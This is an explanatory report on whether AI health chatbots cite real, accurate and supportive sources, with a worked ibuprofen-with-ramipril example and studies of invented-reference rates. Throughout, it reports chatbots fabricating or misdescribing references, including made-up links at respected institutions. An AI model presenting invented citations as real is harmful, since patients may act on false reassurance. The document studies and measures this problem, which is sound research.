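# Source integrity as a clinical safety requirement for AI health information

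## How a chatbot answers a health question and shows its sources

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. People now consult chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot about symptoms, test results and medicines. These chatbots run on language models, which are software that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Their answers often cite sources in footnotes or links, and readers usually assume they can look up the statement that each reference follows. That assumption is safe when the answer has source integrity, which means that every source exists, is described correctly, supports the statement attached to it, and is fit to rely on.

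### Who asks, and how often

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 34% gave at least one of eight health reasons for using a chatbot (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of adults use one to try to find out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to look up treatments, 20% to get help with lab results, and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over.

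The share of adults who turn to AI for health information at least once a month rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation. In OpenAI's own survey, a much higher share, three in five adults, had used AI "in recent months" to understand symptoms, prepare for a visit or follow a clinician's instructions. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026) does not explain how the company drew its sample, so the Pew and KFF figures are safer to rely on.

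The companies' traffic counts are very large but harder to interpret. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah) reports Microsoft's figure of more than 50 million health questions a day, but that total includes the search engine Bing.

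YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health information. The group that matters most for safety is probably even smaller. Gallup found in late 2025 that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of what the AI told them, which means they made that decision without a clinician checking the answer.

Companies now build products for answering health questions. TechTarget's *Are AI chatbots exposing healthcare's patient engagement limits?* describes three launches from January 2026: a health version of ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude for Healthcare from Anthropic, and the Health AI assistant from the clinic chain Amazon One Medical. All three can take a user's medical records into account. Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, also answers health questions.

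### Two routes by which a reference reaches the screen

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short pieces of writing. A common word is usually one token, and a drug name may take several. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. A full answer takes hundreds of these rounds. In symbols, the probability of a text of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

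$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over web pages, books and articles, and at each point adjust its billions of internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Further training then steers the model towards useful and polite answers. The finished model consists of these adjusted numbers, which contain strong traces of passages that appeared often in the training text and faint traces of passages that appeared once, but no catalogue of published works.

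The first way a chatbot can produce a reference is from its training alone, by predicting what text is likely to come next. After "ibuprofen can raise your blood", the next word is almost certain to be "pressure". After "a trial by", the chatbot predicts a surname, then a title, a journal, a year and a page range in the same way. The most likely text tends to match the true reference for a famous paper but may not for an obscure one, and no step in the process looks the paper up. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 24 studies of models that answer patients and found that unreliable citations were a recurring fault, though all 24 studies tested versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has long since replaced.

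The second route is retrieval, in which software turns the patient's question into a search and fetches documents from the web or a chosen collection. It copies labeled passages from them into the model's input, ahead of the question. The model then writes its answer, adding a label after each sentence where a footnote belongs. Finally, the software replaces each label with a title and link from its own record of the search.

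Because the link comes from that record, the chatbot is much less likely to cite a work that does not exist. But the model still generates the sentence before the link token by token, and that sentence can claim more than the passage supports or cite the wrong passage. The search may also have returned a poor page.

Copilot is one example of what a company can do about that last weakness. Its health answers draw on what Tolmachev and colleagues describe as thousands of credible sources. Microsoft chose them using principles from the National Academy of Medicine, and each citation links to the original page. Tolmachev and colleagues do not report how often the linked page supports the sentence that cites it.

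A patient can rarely tell which route produced a footnote. Both kinds look alike on the screen, and one answer can contain both.

### Four tests for a source

The simplest test of a source is whether it exists. A checker can confirm this by searching a catalogue, a database such as PubMed, or the publisher's site.

Next, the citation must describe the work correctly. The author, title, year, journal and link must all belong to that work, and so must any identifier (a code, such as a DOI or PubMed number, that leads to one published work). Checking these details is also largely clerical, and software can do most of it.

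Support is harder to check, because a person or program has to read the source. A source on the right subject supports a statement only if it makes that statement about the same drug, dose and kind of patient, with the same degree of confidence.

Deciding whether a source is fit to rely on takes medical judgement. It depends on who published the work and when, what kind of evidence supports it, and whether the publisher has since withdrawn or replaced it. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a source is reliable enough, but seldom about whether it exists.

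The tests assess whether a chatbot's sources support its statements, which is separate from whether the statements are true. A chatbot may give a correct warning but cite a worthless source, or give a false reassurance and cite a real page that contains the same error.

### Ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets

A patient might ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen while on blood pressure tablets. Questions like this are common. In the Gallup and West Health survey, 46% of recent users had asked AI about the side effects of medicines.

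Britain's National Health Service (NHS) asks people who take medicines for high blood pressure to tell their doctor before they start any type of ibuprofen. Its *Taking ramipril with other medicines and herbal supplements*, reviewed in March 2026, repeats the advice for ramipril, a common blood pressure tablet of the type called ACE inhibitors.

One reason for the caution is that ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and these drugs make the kidneys hold on to salt and water. As the British Heart Foundation explains, they can also make some blood pressure medicines less effective. The other reason is that taking ibuprofen, ramipril and a diuretic (a "water tablet") together can lower the pressure that drives filtration in the kidneys too far. Ibuprofen narrows the small artery that brings blood into each of the kidney's filters, ramipril widens the artery that leads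 out, and the diuretic reduces the fluid in circulation. Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, a New Zealand page for patients, describes taking an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic as safe, but adding an anti-inflammatory as unsafe.

Some people with high blood pressure can still take ibuprofen. SDCEP, a Scottish programme that writes guidance for dentists, allows them up to 1,200 mg a day, with caution, which is also the NHS daily maximum for ordinary 200 mg tablets. But a dentist can take a medical history first, which nobody does for a person buying ibuprofen in a supermarket. A sound short answer to the patient would be to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking any, because it depends on which other tablets they take.

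Suppose the chatbot gives a longer answer with four footnotes. The Healthify and NHS pages are real, but the sentences and footnotes in this table are made up for illustration, including the faults in how the footnotes use those pages.

| Footnote (made up) | Sentence it follows in the answer | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A. Harlow and Pettifer, "Short-course ibuprofen with ramipril and a diuretic", *Journal of Ambulatory Hypertension Care*, 2022 | "A clinical trial found no effect on the kidneys." | Existence: there is no such paper and no such journal |
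| B. Healthify's page on NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines, with a link that opens an article on hay fever | "Ibuprofen on top of ramipril and a water tablet can damage your kidneys." | Correct description: the link belongs to another page |
| C. The NHS page on ramipril and other medicines, with the right title and link | "It is safe to take ibuprofen with ramipril." | Support: the page contains no such statement |
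| D. An undated, unsigned post on the website of a shop that sells painkillers | "You can take ibuprofen every day for months." | Fitness to rely on: the post does make this claim, but nobody should act on it |

Footnote A presents a clinical trial as support for a reassurance, so a patient on ramipril and a diuretic might add an NSAID, the combination that doctors worry about most. The real evidence suggests harm. Medsafe (2013), New Zealand's medicines regulator, described a study in which people who took an NSAID with both drugs had a rate of acute kidney injury 31% higher than people on the two drugs alone, and 82% higher in the first 30 days. The study was observational and these are relative increases, so they are a poor guide to any one person's risk, but they don't support a claim of "no effect".

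With footnote B, the warning is correct, but the patient is harmed by ignoring it. They click the footnote, land on an article about hay fever, decide the warning was a mistake and take the ibuprofen. They may have no other reason to hesitate. In a survey by Kidney Care UK, around three quarters of people with chronic kidney disease had not known before their diagnosis that long or heavy use of NSAIDs could affect the kidneys.

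Footnote C is the hardest of the four to catch. The NHS page describes one painkiller, low-dose aspirin (75 mg a day), as safe with ramipril, and the same line lists ibuprofen among the drugs to tell a doctor about. A model could easily confuse the two, and software that checked only titles and links would miss the error. The patient sees the NHS name, which they have good reason to trust, and skips the call to the pharmacist.

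Even a stricter checker that compared the sentence with its source would accept footnote D, because the two match. The harm is that a reader could take ibuprofen for too long. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* sets a limit of 10 days for tablets and capsules unless a doctor advises otherwise, and warns that long use raises the risk of serious side effects, including stomach bleeding and kidney problems.

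### Whether the information applies to this patient

Even with all four footnotes corrected, the advice may not fit the medicine the patient takes. For example, the chatbot might tell the patient to speak to a doctor before combining ibuprofen with ramipril, and cite the NHS page accurately. That footnote would pass every test, but the patient mentioned only "blood pressure tablets". They may take amlodipine, which is a calcium channel blocker, a different class from ramipril. Healthify says ibuprofen may be less harmful to the kidneys with that class, though it still urges great care. Or they may take ramipril with a diuretic, and then the advice is too mild.

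The person asking a health question may not be the patient. Tolmachev and colleagues analysed more than half a million Copilot conversations about health and wellbeing from January 2026. They found that one in seven of those about symptoms or managing a condition concerned someone else, often a child, partner or ageing parent.

The missing facts are about the patient and appear on no published page, so a better footnote cannot supply them. A chatbot with access to medical records may have some of those facts, and any chatbot can ask for them. If it still lacks them, it can show a flag, a visible statement that the information is general and that the answer depends on which tablets the person takes.

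## Invented references: what counts as one and how often they occur

Researchers have found that chatbots invent anywhere from none to 98% of the references people ask them for. Much of that range reflects real differences between models and between requests. The rest arises because researchers count different things as invented references.

### Four outcomes of a request

A chatbot asked for a reference can give a correct, misdescribed or invented one, or it can decline. A correct reference names a real work and gets every detail right. A misdescribed reference names a real work but has a wrong author, year, journal, link or identifier. An invented reference names a work that does not exist. A chatbot declines when it tells the reader that it has no reliable reference to offer.

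Readers can often still find a misdescribed work by searching for its title, but if the reference is invented, they will find nothing and may assume that the paper is just hard to get hold of. If the AI declines to give a reference, readers at least know that the statement has no source yet.

Studies often use "hallucinated" for both misdescribed and invented references, which makes their rates hard to compare. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for 300 references on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain and nerve conditions. They report that 55% of the references were hallucinated, but that figure includes real papers with a typing error in the volume number, and only 28% of the references cited papers that do not exist.

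### Hard cases

Most hard cases come down to whether the details in the reference lead to one real work.

A reference may have a real title but another paper's identifier. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a published study on fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. That reference is misdescribed, because the title still leads to the study.

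A reference with an invented title counts as invented even if its identifier, such as a DOI, works. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of the 176 references it gave did not exist. It supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those opened real papers on unrelated subjects. Software that checked only whether a DOI worked would have accepted all 21.

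A reference is misdescribed if its title and first author are real but its co-authors are invented. This error is very common, but it does little harm to patients, who can still find the paper.

Blended titles are harder to classify. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, noticed that ChatGPT-5 sometimes merged the titles of similar studies. Such a reference is misdescribed if the authors, journal and pages all belong to one of those studies, because a reader can still find that study, but invented if each detail comes from a different paper. Other researchers use different criteria. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated unless one source matches all its essential details, so a wrong year could be enough. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, allowed one wrong detail but not two.

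A dead link may point to a page that has moved or to one that never existed. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* reports no invented links in the answers of four chatbots, but some links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention no longer worked. Those references count as misdescribed rather than invented, because the addresses once led to real pages. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and class it as hallucinated if the archive has no copy. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of the addresses classed as hallucinated will have been genuine.

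Some answers mention "guidelines" without naming any. A reader can't look up an unnamed guideline, so the mention doesn't count as a reference and belongs to none of the four outcomes. If the chatbot also gives the guideline's issuer and date, the mention counts as a reference because a reader can check it.

A chatbot that seldom gives specific references has few chances to invent one, so a count of invented references can make it look better than it is. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Claude gave no specific reference for 70% of questions about rosacea, a skin condition. The other two chatbots consistently gave references, and their invention rates ranged from 10% to 58%.

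Even with a clear definition, checkers can mistake real references for invented ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used a language model with web search to recheck 75 references that its automated checker had classed as hallucinated, and eight turned out to be real. Counts of invented references may therefore be somewhat high, especially where nobody reviewed the results by hand.

### Twenty-six models without web search

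Topaz and colleagues ran the fullest recent count of invented medical references. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers across ten biomedical fields. They then asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference, including the title, authors, journal, year and a PubMed number or DOI. The models had no web search and had to rely on their training alone. The team ran the test in April and July 2026, looked up every title in four catalogues, and checked possible matches by hand.

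| Outcome | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| Correct in every field | 14.9% |
| Misdescribed: the identifier leads to the paper, but another detail is wrong | 16.0% |
| Misdescribed: the title is real, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Invented | 55.4% |
| Declined | 1.7% |

A patient could use more of these references than the 14.9% figure implies. With the two misdescribed groups included, 43% of responses named a real paper that a reader could find by its title. Most errors in the first misdescribed group were in the author list. When the identifier led to the right paper, the journal was correct 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the rest.

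Accuracy varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a very small model, invented 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with 54.6% of its references correct in every field. Within each developer's range, the smallest model tested was the least likely to produce a real paper with a working identifier. Whether a model was open or proprietary mattered less. The open model DeepSeek-R1 invented 33.6% of its references, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 proprietary models had.

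Newer models did better. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were invented and 31.8% were correct in every field. Topaz and colleagues point out that part of that gain may come from training data that extends to a later date.

The task was also harder than most of what patients ask. Of the 69 removed references, 50 were invented references that had been published. For those 50 passages, the model had no real reference to recall, and there may be no paper that fits. The headline figures combine them with the 19 passages that had carried a real reference. The model was also asked for complete details, which gave it more chances to make a mistake than a request for "a good source" would.

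### Why the denominator matters

The lowest invention rate in the test, 10.2%, belongs to Claude Opus 4.8. But that model declined 52.1% of the time, so it supplied a reference in only 47.9% of its responses. Among the references it did supply, the rate was twice as high:

$$\frac{10.2}{100-52.1}\approx 21.3\%$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented 13.0% and rarely declined. It ranks second as a share of all responses, but ahead of Opus 4.8 as a share of the references a reader sees.

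For a patient wondering whether a reference from Opus 4.8 exists, the relevant rate is 21.3%. A hospital that wants to know how many invented references would reach its patients needs the 10.2% rate, which also counts declined requests, because those produce no false references. A developer could bring the 10.2% rate close to zero with a model that declined almost everything, so a fair comparison also has to report the share of requests declined.

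### Nine chatbots on patients' questions about surgery

A test closer to what patients do gave much better results. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) asked nine chatbots six ordinary questions on 20 August 2025, on topics such as the risks of gallbladder removal and the signs of appendicitis. They asked each question twice, once as it stood and once with "Please provide references" added, and collected 1,249 references.

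Five of the chatbots invented no references: ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Together they supplied more than 1,000 references, so a small sample does not explain the result. The standard ChatGPT-5 invented 1.9% of its references, and DeepSeek's two versions invented 10% and 25%.

Grok 3 had the highest hallucination rate, at about 34%. That figure is based on about 29 references, and the researchers' definition of "hallucination" also covers real references that were irrelevant to the question. Some of the invented references would have been hard for a patient to spot because they included made-up web addresses at respected institutions such as the Mayo Clinic.

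### What web search and the request contribute

Web search probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. In the surgical test, the four chatbots that invented references were the same four that gave references only when asked. The other five usually cited sources without prompting, as a chatbot would if it had just searched for them. This explanation is an inference, because Sidhu and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with and without search.

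Grok 4 gave about 180 references in the surgical test and invented none. In March 2026 Seifi and Seyfi turned off its retrieval, asked it for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, and told it not to fabricate any. Half of its 100 references did not exist. The number invented ranged from none on one topic to nine out of ten on two others. The subject was more specialised than gallbladder surgery, which must account for some of the difference between the two tests. DeepSeek-V3 invented only 8% under the same conditions, so a model without search does not always invent many references.

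Models rarely invent references when they are given real records to cite from. In an experiment for *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose up to ten papers to cite from a set of records in their input. At most 1.2% of each model's citations matched no record in the set.

The form of the request also affects how often chatbots invent references. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five free chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the second half of 2025. They gave each chatbot the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals and asked for ten key references per abstract, each with a DOI, PubMed number and Google Scholar link. Gemini had invented no references in the surgical test, but 78.5% of its references in this one failed every check.

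The checks tested more than whether a paper existed. A real paper would fail them all if its codes were wrong and the original article did not cite it, so the true share of invented references is lower than 78.5%. Even so, the contrast is probably too large for scoring alone to explain. A chatbot can answer a question about appendicitis from dozens of web pages and cite whichever one it found. When asked for ten papers with three codes each, it may not have retrieved all the details and may fill them in by prediction. Gao and colleagues also told each chatbot to confirm its codes, but this did not appear to help.

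Web search lowers the rate of invented references but doesn't eliminate them. Rao and colleagues examined the links that ten models gave when they had web search or worked as "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses had probably never existed. One of the two deep research agents had the highest rate, 13.3%, although it produced by far the most links.

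Health was among the worst of the 32 fields in a second set of questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of health links failed to open, compared with 4.0% of links in mathematics. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the health figures were 7.1% and 5.3%. These failures include real pages that had gone offline.

The same researchers then gave three models a tool for checking links before finishing an answer. The share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%, though the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because sites blocked automated visits.

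### How errors add up over a list

Chatbots often give several references at once, so many lists can contain a fake even when the rate per reference is low. Bernstein and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 recommendations from American guidelines on bone and joint care. Five people each asked all 70 questions in February and March 2026. Web search was available, but they did not control it. Of the 2,736 references they received, 195 (7.1%) were invented.

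At that rate, and if each reference were independent of the others, the chance that a list of ten contained no inventions would be

$$\left(1-\frac{195}{2736}\right)^{10}\approx 0.48$$

or slightly worse than a coin toss. The independence assumption is generous to the arithmetic and probably wrong. Bad references tend to come together, with as many as seven inventions in one answer, and when they cluster, more of the other lists are clean than the formula predicts.

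Fully correct references cluster in the same way. Only 49% of the references were right in every detail. If each reference's accuracy were independent of the others, a typical list of eight would be entirely correct less than 1% of the time, but 8% of the lists were. Differences in length explain part of that gap, since shorter lists are more likely to be entirely correct. The topic probably matters as well, because Bernstein and colleagues noticed that references to well-known studies with distinctive titles seemed more likely to be right.

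The researchers counted any study missing from PubMed as invented, which makes their count slightly too broad because PubMed doesn't include some real studies. The most common fault was a wrong PubMed number, in 37% of references, followed by a wrong title, in 31%. Their standard for a correct reference was strict. They gave a small slip in a title the same weight as a completely wrong title, so a determined reader may still have been able to find the paper from many of the faulty references.

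### Older studies, and the models nobody has tested

The alarming figures that still circulate mostly describe early versions of ChatGPT. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) summarizes six early studies with a total of 732 references, 51% of which were invented. In the five medical studies, the rate of invented references ranged from 17% to 69%.

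Tools built around search already invented far fewer references in 2024. For *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians asked six tools for medical articles in August and September 2024. ChatGPT invented about 70% of its references and Perplexity 3%. OpenEvidence, a medical tool that gives healthcare providers fuller access, invented none.

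That study came out in October 2026, two years after the tests, and such delays are common. An audit in *BMJ Open* drew wide attention in April 2026 but used chatbots from February 2025. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that none of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate reference list, and that references averaged 40% for completeness. But one of the five was ChatGPT 3.5, a version from November 2022, according to PsyPost. The researchers had also written their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. Although the audit is good evidence about chatbots of that period, it is weak evidence about current ones.

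The newest model that Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026, and no comparable count seems to exist for any model released since June. Newer models have tended to invent fewer references, so the latest ones may well do better than the 35.3% measured for earlier 2026 models.

### Invented references in published papers

Researchers use chatbots too, and some of the references that chatbots invent have ended up in medical journals. In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, a team led by Topaz scanned 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and checked the 97 million references that carried a PubMed number. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reprints much of the audit.

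Only about one in 24,000 of the references checked was invented, but the rise in the share of papers containing at least one is more worrying. That share was one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, although paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct also produce invented references.

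The audit probably missed many invented references. It excluded every reference without a PubMed number, and more than half of the invented references that Seifi and Seyfi found had no identifier. But reviewers who checked a sample of the flagged references agreed with 91% of the classifications, so a small share of the 4,046 will be real works.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and reached a much higher number. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from papers in PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Typing errors and obscure sources always leave some titles unmatched, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. They estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

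The estimated rate of invented references in PubMed Central was 0.27% in August 2025, or roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. The *Lancet* audit found about 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of that year. The difference in method probably explains most of this more than twentyfold gap between two studies of the same archive. The audit counted only references individually confirmed as invented, so its figure is best read as a minimum. The higher estimate would also include the effect of anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022.

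Once an invented reference is in a paper, it tends to stay there. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication and found that 85% of the non-existent references remained after peer review and editing. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers the audit flagged. In one of those papers, 18 of the 30 references were invented. Some invented references have already appeared in systematic reviews, the summaries of evidence that doctors rely on when they write guidelines.

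Publication also makes an invented reference easier to find. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a study that does not exist can get an entry once a paper cites it. A patient who searches for the title will then see a result and may take it as proof that the study is real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their own method could make the same error, because it accepts a title as real if several papers cite it.

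So far, models do not seem to be repeating these invented references. When Topaz and colleagues gave models the 50 passages that had appeared in print with an invented reference, the models that invented a reference generally produced a different one. But a chatbot with web search could still retrieve a paper containing an invented reference and repeat that reference. To confirm that a work exists, a checker therefore needs to find the work itself or its record at the publisher or in PubMed, not just a mention of its title.

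## Why language models invent references

A language model produces invented and correct references the same way, by predicting one token after another. Whether a reference is real depends first on how often its details appeared in the training text, and then on what later training taught the model to do when it lacks those details.

### A fixed form with arbitrary contents

Almost every medical reference has the same layout: surnames and initials, a title, a journal, a year, a volume, page numbers and perhaps a code. That layout appears millions of times in a model's training data, so the model learns it almost perfectly. But nothing about ibuprofen or kidneys implies that a trial's second author is called Okafor or that its PubMed number ends in 7. A model can get such details right only if that particular reference appeared in its training data, usually many times.

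In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The three gave different titles, years and universities. ChatGPT got the university right and missed the year by one. None of the titles was correct, though each would suit a dissertation on machine learning.

Larger tests also show that models can format a reference correctly and still get its contents wrong. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 references from nine open models on 50 topics in computer science. They asked for eight citation styles, and the error rate for any one detail varied by less than four percentage points between styles.

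Date limits have a similar effect because they leave fewer real papers to recall. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models for references to support 144 claims, sometimes only from a set range of years. With the date limit, the share of references that the researchers could confirm as real fell steeply, but the references were just as well formed.

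Some details of a reference are easier for a model to get right because it can partly predict them. A few dozen journals publish most trials of blood pressure drugs, so guessing the journal from the subject has a fair chance of being right. The first author's name appears wherever another paper mentions the work as "Smith et al.", while the co-authors' names appear mainly in full reference lists. A DOI starts with a code for the publisher and often includes an abbreviation of the journal's name, but a PubMed number is a serial number with no pattern to learn. When Topaz and colleagues accepted only PubMed numbers as identifiers, the share of responses that gave a real paper with a working identifier fell from 30.9% to 18.0%.

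Long details also offer more chances to fail. Suppose a model gets each name in a list of eight authors right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole list will be right only

$$0.9^{8}\approx 0.43$$

or 43% of the time, and the same arithmetic applies to an eight-digit PubMed number. This is probably why models so often name the right first author and journal and then make up the co-authors and the code.

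When invented references name real researchers, they tend to name prolific and widely cited ones. In Zhao and colleagues' audit of published papers, these researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. A model fills in a name that appears often in its training text, which makes the reference more convincing to a reader who knows the field.

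### How often a model has to meet a paper

A paper's citation count is a rough guide to how often it appears in training text. Niimi (2025) used citation counts this way to test GPT-4.1 in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asking for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but got at least one detail wrong, and 17 were invented.

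Among the real papers, the more citations a paper had, the more accurate GPT-4.1's reference was. Accuracy rose fastest at about 90 citations, and references to papers with 1,248 or more citations were nearly perfect. Both numbers are rough, and 1,248 is just the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group. The whole result also comes from one model and a small sample. But very few medical papers reach a thousand citations, so a model without search probably has only partial recall of most of the medical literature.

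Niimi also found that models learn the parts of a reference at different rates. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citations rose. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even after that. The accuracy of the year had no relation to citations. Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when researchers were most active on the topic.

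Topaz and colleagues reported higher accuracy for journals and years, with models getting both right more than 95% of the time, but only among references whose identifier led to the right paper. Those are the references a model has learned best. Where the title was real but the identifier failed, the journal was right in 67.7% of cases and the year in 65.0%. Niimi's breakdown also left out the completely correct references, which lowers its scores. Computer science papers also tend to appear first as a preprint and later at a conference, so one title can have two years and two places of publication.

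Language models can get the reference for even a famous paper wrong if it resembles another paper. GPT-4.1 attributed a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. They had published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers had written surveys with similar titles. The model appears to have merged these titles, much as ChatGPT-5 merged the titles of similar studies on bone and joint care. This kind of error is likely to be common in medicine, where a great many trials have nearly identical titles.

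Models with web search still rely partly on memory. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and authors of 931 papers, a quarter of them medical, and asked for the full references. The share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. If the models had copied every detail from search results, a paper's fame should have mattered little. Part of the gap comes instead from the time search engines take to index new papers, and Rao and Callison-Burch see signs of this delay in their data.

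### Facts that appear only once

A language model would make some errors even if its training text contained none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved this for base models, which have had only the first stage of training. For facts that follow no pattern, a well-calibrated base model must make false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

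A training text might, for example, contain ten statements about birthdays, of which five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two each concern a person who appears nowhere else. The share of statements about people who appear only once is therefore 20%. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, that share is also a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement will be about somebody new. A base model imitates its training text, so about a fifth of the birthday statements it produces will be about people whose birthdays were not in that text. It has to guess those dates, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

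The model may well have memorised the birthdays of people who appear once in the training data. Its errors concern people who do not appear at all, and the number of people who appear once can be used to estimate how often those missing people will come up.

The 2025 version states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

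Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Ten statements are far too few for the formula, because the third term would swamp the rest. With 100 million examples, $s$ at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, it gives

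$$0.20-0.0055-0.0146-0\approx 0.18$$

so at least 18% of the model's responses about birthdays would be false.

The proof compares writing with the easier task of labelling statements as true or false, given an even mix of true statements and random false ones. Any model that can write can also do this, by marking a statement as true if it assigns it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in labelling. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the model will often mislabel them, so it must also often get them wrong when it writes.

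Calibration is the assumption that matters most. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. For a language model, $\delta$ measures calibration more loosely. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates above a certain probability and those answers' actual share of the training text. The first stage of training tends to bring $\delta$ close to zero. If there were a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

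The proof also assumes that the training text contains no false statements and that people later ask the same mix of questions as the text contains. Neither assumption holds in practice, which should raise the error rate. A subtler difficulty is that the 2023 version, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could contain. By that definition, a model trained on medical papers would not be hallucinating if it repeated an invented reference that a journal had printed.

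### Whether this floor applies to references

Kalai and Vempala's theorem mostly does not explain why models invent paper titles, as they point out themselves. The theorem concerns facts that appear only once in the training data, and few titles do. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on the author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Very new papers are the exception because other sites have not had time to list them, and these are the papers patients want when they ask for "the latest research".

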